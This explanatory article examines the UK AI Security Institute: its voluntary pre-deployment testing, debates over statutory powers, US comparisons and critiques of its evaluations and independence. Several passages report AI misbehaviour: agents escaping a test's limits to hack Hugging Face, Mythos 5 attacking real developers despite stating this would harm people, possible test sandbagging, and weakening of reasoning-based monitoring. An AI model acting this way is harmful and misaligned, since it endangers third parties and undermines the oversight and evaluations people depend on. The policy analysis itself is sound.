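# Criticisms of the UK AI Safety Institute and the debate over giving it legal powers

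## What the institute does and what it has no power to require

The AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the British government that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It concentrates on frontier AI, a loose term for the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Its main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Where it can, it tests a model before the developer releases it (pre-deployment testing), so that the developer and ministers learn of a problem in time to act.

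No law requires developers to take part in the institute's testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that the institute relies on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests, and that changing this would take legislation. They broadly admire the institute and call its first three years highly effective, but much of the criticism of it starts from this reliance on goodwill.

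### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. That November, Sunak hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and used it to turn the taskforce into a permanent body. The UK government's founding document for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is a command paper, a policy statement that ministers present to Parliament and that makes no law.

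Ministers gave two main reasons for having such a body. Companies did most of the testing of their own advanced models, without a common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also draw on knowledge so sensitive that only a government can run them. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its findings would inform later regulation, but the "Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation."

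Three months after its launch, the AI Safety Institute (2024) reported having two dozen researchers. In November 2026, the AI Security Institute's website listed more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year, and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The total headcount is higher because the staff figure excludes the policy, strategy and operations teams. In *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announced the hiring of one of the institute's strategists, the Cooperative AI Foundation described the institute's growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over two years.

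The institute's leadership changed in the summer of 2026. Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, became director in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). He replaced the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Nate Burnikell, who has worked at the institute since it began, became chief strategy officer. Jade Leung left her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the original taskforce, still chairs the institute.

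It is unclear which department the institute now belongs to. It was launched as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the government was dividing DSIT's functions among other departments, and that responsibility for the institute "will move to the Cabinet Office", which supports the Prime Minister and the cabinet. The announcement gave no completion date. The institute's website still placed it in DSIT on 30 November, when it carried de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

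The website is probably out of date, and as of early December 2026 the institute appears to belong to the Cabinet Office. By August UKTN was calling DSIT a scrapped department. The Cabinet Office issued the news of Leung's appointment and Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a September statement to Parliament in which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, covered the institute's work. Narayan also holds a post in the new business and science department, but the July announcement assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office alone.

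### A pre-deployment test, step by step

The institute cannot test every new model, so it chooses which ones to test by estimated risk. In 2024 it named two rough proxies for that risk: how much computing power was used to train the model, and how widely people would be able to use it.

The institute can choose a model to test, but the developer has to agree to provide access. Leading companies had pledged "priority access" to the institute's predecessor, the taskforce, earlier in 2023. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government promised only to "seek" the same for the institute. Because the institute cannot demand a model, it cannot set the terms of access either. A developer can hand the model over late, allow a few days when the testers want weeks, or supply a version that differs from the one it will eventually release.

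Once the testers have access, they use several kinds of evaluation, and the AI Safety Institute described four:

- Automated question sets give a broad but shallow reading of what a model knows. In one early exercise the institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%.
- In red-teaming, experts spend time with a model and try to break its safeguards. Early work with the company Faculty AI broke them at once with basic prompting. More sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.
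- Human uplift studies compare what a would-be attacker can do with the model and what the same person could do with existing tools such as web search.
- Agent evaluations give the model tools and a goal, then track how far it gets unaided. At the Bletchley summit the institute showed work by the research group METR in which an agent set out to steal a volunteer student's login details. It researched the student well and drafted a plausible email, but never managed to set up an account to send it from.

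Those examples are old, and the models in them were weak by present standards. In September 2026 Narayan gave Parliament the institute's figures for cyber tasks. Since late 2024, the longest task that a leading model could be relied on to finish had been doubling in length every five months, and most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. The institute now also studies whether a model behaves as its developer intended, whether people could keep control of one that did not, and how far AI could sway people's views.

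The institute has no right to information during this stage. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found, and some of that would help outside testers decide where to look. Under the founding paper, the institute and private companies share information "on a voluntary basis", so the developer can decline the testers' requests.

The institute then gives its findings to the developer as feedback, without guaranteeing that they are accurate. The UK government hoped in 2023 that companies would respond by "taking action where governments identify potential risks". They may well do so, since a developer has its own reasons to fix a safeguard that outsiders broke quickly. But the institute cannot require a developer to fix a problem, allow a second test to check the fix, or even reply. The results also go to the government, which can use them to prepare for a model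 whatever the developer does.

The AI Safety Institute undertook to publish "a select portion" of its results and to restrict information that was proprietary, sensitive or relevant to national security. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the outcome. This is a reasonable precaution against a developer tuning its model to the test, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. The institute also cannot make a developer publish the findings or make its proprietary information public.

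The final step is release, which the developer alone decides. The founding paper defines an evaluation as something other than a pass/fail test, and it sets no conditions for deployment. The institute does not certify any model as safe and accepts no responsibility for what companies choose to release; in 2024 it called itself "a secondary check". It cannot require a company to delay, change or withdraw a product. These disclaimers were part of the design from the start. One clear advantage is that no company can honestly advertise its model as approved by the British government.

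### Footing, access and stopping

In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that Britain's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created an inspectorate of four people in 1833. The institute, by contrast, has experts but no law for them to enforce.

Calls to put the institute into law are therefore natural, but they can mean at least three things, which people often conflate. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in September whether the government was considering "additional statutory requirements" for frontier AI companies. The phrase could have covered a duty to submit models for testing, a ban on releasing dangerous ones, or something milder, such as a duty to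 report incidents. The promised AI bill raises the same question of which powers people mean.

A *statutory footing* means that an Act of Parliament establishes the institute and sets out its duties. At present, a policy paper does this. One government created the institute, the next renamed it, and in 2026 ministers moved it to another department by announcement. The original promise of funding for the rest of the decade depended on the institute showing that it still needed the money. An Act would make the institute much harder to abolish, but would not have to give it any powers over companies.

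A *power to compel access* is a legal right to demand access to a model, or information about it, with a penalty for refusal. A *power to stop* is a legal right to restrict, delay or ban a model's release or use.

Suppose a fictional company, Northmoor, has built a powerful model and plans to release it in six weeks. The institute asks to test it. Northmoor refuses because testing would take up its engineers' time and it does not want outsiders handling the model.

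As of early December 2026, Northmoor would be within its rights. The institute could tell ministers, who could complain publicly, and it could examine the model after release, when the public would also have access.

If an Act gave the institute only a statutory footing, with a duty to assess frontier models and report to Parliament every year, Northmoor could still lawfully refuse. Refusing might cause it some embarrassment, because the refusal might appear in a report that MPs could question ministers about. The Act would also prevent ministers from quietly winding up the institute because Northmoor found it a nuisance. This would be of some value to the institute's staff and to anyone who worries about political pressure on them.

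With a power to compel access, the institute can serve Northmoor with a notice to hand over the model and, if the Act also covers information, the results of the company's own tests. Whether Northmoor complies would depend largely on the penalty, since a small fine might cost it less than a late launch. If it complies and the testers find that the model can guide a novice through breaking into a company's network, and that they can get past its safeguards within hours, Northmoor can still read their report and legally release the model on the day it had planned. The country does gain a warning, because ministers know what is coming and can tell hospitals and banks to prepare.

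Only a power to stop would let someone order Northmoor to wait until it had repaired the safeguards. A minister or a separate regulator, rather than the institute, could give that order based on the institute's findings. The institute could then remain a body that tests and does not regulate, as it has always described itself.

In practice the last two powers overlap, which may be why people confuse them. An authority that could ban a model but had no right to examine it would have little basis for its decision. But if the law barred the release of any model that had not gone through testing, Northmoor would have to submit its model before selling it, and the institute would get access without a separate power to demand it.

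Such a rule would still leave a gap if it applied only to release, because Northmoor could keep the model in-house and run it untested for its own research. In-house use can be dangerous. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) got past the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Narayan told Parliament that this summer's incidents of this kind, which also involved Anthropic and the institute itself, all arose in testing or development environments. A ban on release would not cover what a company does in those environments, so a power to stop would have to cover in-house use as well.

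## How voluntary access to models has held up, and how the United States compares

The voluntary system dates from the Bletchley summit, where Sunak announced on 2 November 2023 that a group of governments and AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The agreement had no legal force and did not specify which models a company would hand over, how long before release, or to which governments. Most later disputes have been about one of these points.

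### The first disputes, 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not let the institute test their forthcoming models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

The Commons science committee took up the report in May. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the committee asked for a list of the models the institute had tested before release, a summary of the findings, and an account of any changes developers had made or declined to make. It also wanted ministers to name any company that had refused access and give the company's reasons. The MPs hedged by writing "if true" and referring to a "reported agreement" at Bletchley. This was sensible, because the published summit statement was too vague for anyone to show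 that a particular company had broken it.

Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether the institute had tested all the models the companies had agreed to provide, and got no response. Within days Parliament dissolved for a general election.

Access then improved. In November and December 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Politico had criticised OpenAI, and an Anthropic co-founder had doubted the idea of such testing, but both companies were taking part by the end of the year.

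The next dispute was about a different set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed in May 2024 at a second summit, held in Seoul. The companies promised to assess the risks of their models, to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. They also promised to be open about how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing those risks.

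Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish safety information about it until weeks later. That August, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, which accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them, and that Gemini 2.5, like its other models, had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by the institute.

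That reply gives no date for the institute's testing, and timing is crucial in a system meant to catch problems before release. The wording of the commitments did give Google a defence, since "if at all" allowed a signatory to involve no government. Its slowness in publishing was harder to defend, because that part of the commitments was meant to ensure openness.

### Autumn 2026

The US government became an obstacle to access in June 2026, when it restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could get around their safeguards. Britain hoped for an exemption, but White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of one, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026). The US later lifted the restrictions.

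In July, CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the most capable new models, citing two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen who could join their own restricted-access programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

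Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September without first giving the institute access. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

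An explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity.

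The senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official also said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", because the developers were American companies. The security argument makes some sense, since a model that is very good at finding software flaws gives defenders a head start if they see it first, and each extra organisation that holds it adds to the risk of a leak. But British hospitals and banks would benefit from a head start too, and they get none while their government waits.

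Accounts differ on which models the institute missed. Taken model by model, the evidence is as follows:

- **Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, 1 September).** Withheld. Anthropic's own announcement limited it to US organisations, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in September that the institute had not received it.
- **GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 3 September).** Not withheld. De Zoete said the institute had tested it before release, according to Koopman (2026), in *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*.
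- **Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI), all launched on 22 September.** Uncertain. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took Politico's report to cover these three, and counted Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Neither company confirmed this when Kelly asked.

So there is one established case and three possible ones. The models in the three possible cases had already launched two days before Politico's story came out, and the summaries by Reuters and Stan refer only to "new" models, so the request may well have been about the next models to be released.

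Astra's case is puzzling if Washington applied its policy to every model. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity capability as "critical", so the model was not too weak to cause concern. The simplest explanation is that the White House asked for first access rather than exclusive access, and that American testers had finished with Astra in time. Alternatively, officials may have described the policy as settled when they had applied it unevenly.

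It is also uncertain whether the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. The company declined to comment to Politico. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the institute had documented unusual behaviour by the previous model, Mythos 5, in July, but that Anthropic had not linked the two events. The White House request, together with the American-only release, is the more likely explanation. Still, a company that wanted to punish a tester for bad publicity could withhold a model in the same way.

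The British response was mild. De Zoete said the institute retained "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers". The Cabinet Office told the press that the institute continued to collaborate closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Neither criticised Washington in public, perhaps because they were lobbying it in private.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the Telegraph's account that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied behind the scenes. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the White House and the two companies named in the original request did not immediately respond to questions from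 Reuters.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The gap was longer for Mythos 5.1, which launched 40 days before the report of the reversal. That report concerned unreleased models, so it does not show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1.

### Would a power to compel access have helped?

A legal power to require access to models would probably have helped the institute in 2024 and 2025. Only the companies' own preferences limited its access then, and a legal notice backed by a serious penalty would have given them a stronger reason to grant it.

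The events of autumn 2026 are a harder case. Suppose that Northmoor, the fictional developer from the previous section, is based in California. The institute serves it with a notice to hand over a new model, and the White House asks it not to comply. Much depends on whether the White House is making a request or giving an order. Most accounts of the September episode describe a request, although Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing.

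If the White House is making a request, Northmoor could cite a British legal duty in response. Asking the company to break an ally's law is more awkward than asking it to delay something voluntary. That might persuade US officials to drop the request, or lead the two governments to negotiate sooner. But Northmoor would also consider how each government could punish it. The US had cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models only three months earlier, and few British fines would cost Northmoor as much as a similar cutoff.

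If the United States uses export controls instead, Northmoor cannot lawfully comply with the British notice, because Parliament cannot release an American company from American law. Britain could fine Northmoor's London office, but that would punish the company for obeying its own government and would not give Britain the model.

The reach of a British Act would also depend on its drafting. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so a duty that applied to models on sale in Britain would not have covered it. Parliament could extend an Act to models that nobody in Britain can buy, but ministers would struggle to justify that and even more to enforce it. Google DeepMind is a partial exception among the leading developers because its headquarters are in London, where a British court order carries more weight, though its parent company is American.

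Access returned in October without any such power. The Telegraph credits Narayan's lobbying, and it may be right, but American policy was changing anyway. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, a departure from his earlier resistance to binding requirements. The White House can withdraw access as easily as it restored it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. They suggest it put more effort into work that does not depend on early access, such as helping to set requirements for the private firms that test AI systems.

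### What goodwill has bought

Despite these disputes, the institute had evaluated more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025, some of them before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-deployment work with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. A body with no legal powers might easily have had far less access.

The depth of access matters as much as the number of models. In the July test that went wrong, the institute was running a version of Mythos 5 without safety filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Filters block dangerous requests, so testing the filtered product partly measures the filters. Few companies would want to share an unfiltered version with an outsider, but testing it shows what the model itself can do, and therefore what a thief or a user who had defeated the safeguards could do with it.

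The institute's follow-up study is also evidence that the relationship with Anthropic survived September. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the July test as a simulation, ran Mythos 5 through it repeatedly, analysed the model's reasoning and compared the model with those of other providers. The results, which the institute published on 23 October, were unflattering to Anthropic. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people.

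Defenders of the voluntary approach can argue from this that testers learn more through trust than they would through compulsion. A legal notice obtains only what it lists, and testers facing a new model often don't know what to list until the developer's engineers tell them. If a company expects its disclosures to be used in an enforcement case, it has good reason to have its engineers refer every question to a lawyer instead of helping freely.

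This is plausible, but it cannot be tested against the British record, because the institute has never had a power to compel access. A power can also be used rarely, leaving day-to-day cooperation unchanged and serving as a backstop when cooperation fails. The experience with Anthropic supports both sides. In July the institute had access to an unfiltered Mythos 5, but by September it had no access to the successor. Both outcomes were at Anthropic's discretion, which it exercised taking Washington into account.

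### The American counterpart

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week the British one began, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research and standards agency within the Commerce Department. Like the British institute, it had no power to demand models. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to their major new models before and after release. These were more formal than the Bletchley understanding because each was a signed document between the agency and one company, but they were still voluntary.

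Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the US institute's first director left the following month. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reorganised the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He argued that censorship and regulation had been passed off as national security, and that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. CAISI kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and gained new tasks, including assessing foreign AI systems and resisting what the department saw as burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That autumn it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

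In late September 2026, Trump ordered the government to call AI "Super Intelligence", and on the same occasion technology executives signed a voluntary pact to regulate themselves (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). By mid-October, CAISI had been renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre has since been losing what independence it had. On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a version of the same story, adds that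 the link to the White House was informal, in that the centre's officials had been asked to report to a White House office while the centre formally remained a division of the Commerce Department.

| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million a year (November 2026) | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) |
| Mandate | Test frontier models and inform government; no regulatory role | Test models for national security risks, set voluntary standards, assess foreign systems, defend American firms against foreign rules |
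| Legal basis | Policy paper; no Act of Parliament | Decisions of the executive; Congress passed no law for its founding or its 2025 reorganisation |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary, by signed agreement |
| Leadership in late 2026 | Director in post since August | No permanent leader |

The budget figures are from different years, so the ratio between them is only approximate, but the gap is large. Bloomberg calls the British institute the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and the Associated Press describes the American centre as "tiny".

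On paper the two bodies are about equally exposed to a change of government, because in both countries ministers or officials can rename, redirect or move them without a vote. But politicians have kept the British institute's testing work intact under Sunak, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, while the American one was given a different purpose after a single change of president. This may be partly luck, since no British government since 2023 has come to power hostile to the idea of such a body.

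The American centre's weakness also doesn't mean that the American government is weak. The government's influence over the companies in 2026 came from export controls and from White House offices that could phone a chief executive, and it would have had both without the centre. Britain has a much stronger testing body but much less influence over the developers.

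## How much the institute's tests show and how independent it is

Access to a model lets the AI Safety Institute test it, but does not determine how much the test reveals. Much of the criticism on that point comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how data and AI affect society. Its short essay *Safety first?* (May 2024) argued that the AI Safety Institute's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems are safe. Its longer study, *Under the radar?* (July 2024), covers AI evaluation in general.

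For the study, the researchers reviewed the published literature and interviewed 16 experts: four from companies that develop models, four from independent evaluation organisations, and eight mostly from universities and civil society. They finished the interviews by April 2024, so the experts had seen very little of the institute's own work. Sixteen people are also too few to show how common a view is. But 13 of them, including two of the four from developers, agreed that an evaluation can show a model to be unsafe but cannot prove it safe.

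### Why a good test result proves little

A general-purpose model can go wrong in an almost unlimited number of ways, so testers who find no problems may have looked in the wrong places. If they do find a way past a safeguard, it shows only the minimum level of risk, since someone with more time or skill may find a worse one. One interviewee contrasted this with aviation, where the hazards are specific and easier to identify.

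The Ada Lovelace researchers' most basic objection is that safety depends on how a model is used as well as on the model itself. Testers of a new drug or jet engine know roughly how it will be used, but a model such as GPT-4 ends up in many products. The harm it does depends on each product's design, the tools the product gives the model, and the product's users. Suppose a test finds no biological weapons risk in a model from Northmoor, the fictional developer. A hospital that builds an advice app on that model would learn almost nothing from the result about whether the app will mislead patients.

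This objection is stronger for everyday harms than for the ones the institute concentrates on. A model that can find unknown flaws in banking software is worrying whichever product it is used in. Even so, the interviewees had trouble translating test scores into risk. If a model does better than its predecessor on a test of weapons knowledge, nobody can say how much more likely an attack has become.

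Limited access weakens the results further. In 2024 outside testers usually sent a model prompts and read its answers, without seeing the training data. They could not rule out that the model had met the test questions in training, which could inflate its score. They also could not be sure that they had the right version, because small later changes can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably or undo its safety features. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the model that testers see has little relation to the one that the public gets.

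The researchers concluded that testing is meaningful only if a regulator can keep a product off the market, as medicines regulators can. Several interviewees doubted that companies would act on bad results unless forced to. One described companies that avoided evaluations so that nobody could hold them responsible for flaws discovered later.

That conclusion overlooks the value of a warning to ministers and fits poorly with the researchers' own findings. They ranked licensing, which requires a model to be tested before sale, as the least workable of three uses of current evaluations. They also advised policymakers to be wary of basing substantial decisions on evaluations alone. If a test cannot show that a model is safe, a regulator who approves the model because of it may falsely reassure the public.

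The Ada Lovelace Institute, which called for an AI regulator in 2026, argued that approval powers give regulators in other industries the leverage to set standards, and that AI tests will develop in the public's interest only once someone holds similar powers. This is plausible, but the regulator would have to make its early decisions on poor evidence.

### What still holds in 2026

Parts of the 2024 critique are out of date. The complaint about prompt-only access does not apply to the institute's best cases, such as its work on Mythos 5 without filters. Testing without filters also reduces the bait-and-switch worry, because a model without filters should be at least as dangerous as the filtered product. The worry remains for findings about safeguards, which apply only to the safeguards tested, and for any tools or training the developer adds later.

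Even with better access, the institute would have limited time for testing. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests come first and take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If these turn up something concerning, staff spend one to two weeks on tests that include manual work. The most serious cases get several weeks of expert red-teaming and sometimes trials with human participants. This saves effort, but experts may never examine a dangerous ability that the automated tests miss. The staff called it an open question how well the quick tests predict the results of the slow ones.

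The staff were equally frank about abilities their tests might miss. A model's first answer is often not the best it can do, so testers reword prompts, train the model further or connect it to other software to get better results. The staff wrote that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to get close to what a well-motivated user could achieve. Such a user can experiment for months after release, while the testers have a few weeks before it. They also mentioned a concern that someone might in future manipulate a system to fail particular tests, making it look weaker than it is.

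Developers typically supervise an AI agent by having a second AI system review its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it plans. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reported from the institute's pre-deployment tests that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible were weakening. This is bad for testers as well as developers, since the institute's investigation of Mythos 5 relied partly on reading the model's reasoning.

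A few days earlier, the institute had written to the Prime Minister that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when a company's safety assessment differs from the public one.

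### The record, and who can check it

The institute does have results to set against these doubts, though outsiders can check some of them much more easily than others.

The most important claim is that testers find flaws and developers fix them before release. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* quotes Kanishka Narayan saying this when the institute published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The figure of dozens of vulnerabilities, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri repeat, comes from DSIT's annual report. An outsider cannot tell from such a count how serious the flaws were, whether developers fixed them all, or whether developers would have found them without the institute.

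In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each described changes they had made to their safeguards after the institute's testers got past them. Companies like to look cooperative, but few like to admit that outsiders defeated their safeguards, so these accounts are some evidence that the institute's tests find real weaknesses.

According to the institute's trends report, its red-teamers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. An amateur would presumably need longer than these specialists, though several hours is not much of an obstacle to a determined criminal. The institute may deserve some credit for the improvement, but developers were also working on their safeguards,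 and the published trend does not separate the two effects.

Outsiders are better placed to check the institute's public research. On its website, the AI Security Institute reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so a sceptic with enough computing power could run similar tests. The institute also published a large study in the journal *Science* on how chatbots persuade people, and had to satisfy reviewers from outside government to do so.

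The institute's most widely adopted product is Inspect, free software for writing and running evaluations. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Because the code is public, other researchers can find its faults. Wide use shows that the software is good, but not that the institute's confidential tests are accurate. The evidence is therefore strongest for the institute's tools and open research, and weakest for its main purpose, confidential work on unreleased models.

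### Independence from the companies

Outsiders have to take much of that confidential work on trust, so it matters whom the testers depend on. The institute's staff wrote in *Early lessons* that outside evaluators often have legitimacy through their "independence and absence of conflicts of interest". The institute has no product to sell, so it is in a better position than a developer testing its own model. But it needs the developer's permission to test the model, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

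One of the people interviewed for *Under the radar?* thought that this kind of reliance could compromise an evaluation. A tester might drop an awkward line of inquiry or soften a report, and no outsider would know. *Under the radar?* does not cite any finding that the institute changed to please a company. The events of autumn 2026 do show outside influence over which models the institute sees, and when.

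The institute's October study of Mythos 5 is some evidence of its independence, because the institute published unflattering results about a company whose cooperation it needed. But the institute was not neutral, because the incident had happened in its own testing, and testers would rather find fault with a model than with their own test setup.

Developers may also influence the institute through its staff. Jade Leung, now the vice-chair, worked at OpenAI before she joined, and Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute pays less than the private sector, so an employee who might later want a job at a developer has some reason not to offend one. But developers employ many of the people who understand these models best, and refusing to hire them would probably make the institute worse at testing, even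 though it would be more independent.

Some rules limit conflicts of interest. When Ian Hogarth became chair of the original taskforce in 2023, the government announced that he would sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models that the taskforce was to study. General government rules also allow a department to impose conditions, such as a waiting period, on civil servants who leave for outside jobs. These rules deal with money and job offers, but do much less about friendships or the shared assumptions of people who trained in the same few companies.

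The institute also does research with companies it tests. It has expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind under a new research agreement, and describes part of its work as "collaborating with top AI companies to improve their safety and security". This work is useful, and testers may learn the most about a model from it, but anyone who has helped design a safeguard has a stake in its passing the test.

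Confidentiality makes all of this harder to judge. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, told the Prime Minister on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in a publication by the evaluator METR, a private research group, according to the transcript he posted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute is open to the same pressure, because a company that shares its secrets voluntarily can make confidentiality a condition.

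At that session Burnham called for independent experts to check how developers manage risk, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Embedded inspectors would see far more than visitors do, but they would also work alongside the people whose work they were judging.

### Ministers and the change of name

Ministers have openly influenced what the institute works on. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Ten days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the national security community, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

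Kyle also said that the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. He said his department dealt with those subjects instead through its AI assurance work and a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He did not claim that either would examine frontier models before release, so it is doubtful that they replaced what a tester with early access could have done.

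The word "always" is only partly accurate. Misuse and cyber-attacks were priorities from the start, but in its first year the institute also listed societal impacts, including psychological risks and whether AI gives people safe and beneficial advice. The Opinio Juris commentary *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) described the original mandate as broad and said British policy had since taken a "sharp turn". The institute's own turn was less sharp, since it kept studying persuasion and Kyle's statement included the risk that models might cause harm without a malicious user.

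The narrower remit is defensible. Even a large team cannot study everything, and the institute's staff had already written in *Early lessons* that they favoured the most severe risks and areas where government has special expertise, such as national security. Universities and charities can study bias in a released chatbot, but they cannot easily find out whether it helps someone build a weapon. However, the narrower remit disadvantages people whom the remaining tests overlook. The Ada Lovelace researchers had found that existing evaluations were particularly poor at assessing effects on minority communities, and the new remit gave the institute less reason to improve them.

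Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the American research group AI Now, saw the tie to the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning to military and security uses of frontier AI. She argued that attackers can exploit such systems or extract sensitive training data from them. She welcomed the possibility that the institute would investigate these risks, but feared that superficial checks in the name of security would give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready". In her view, proper evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships".

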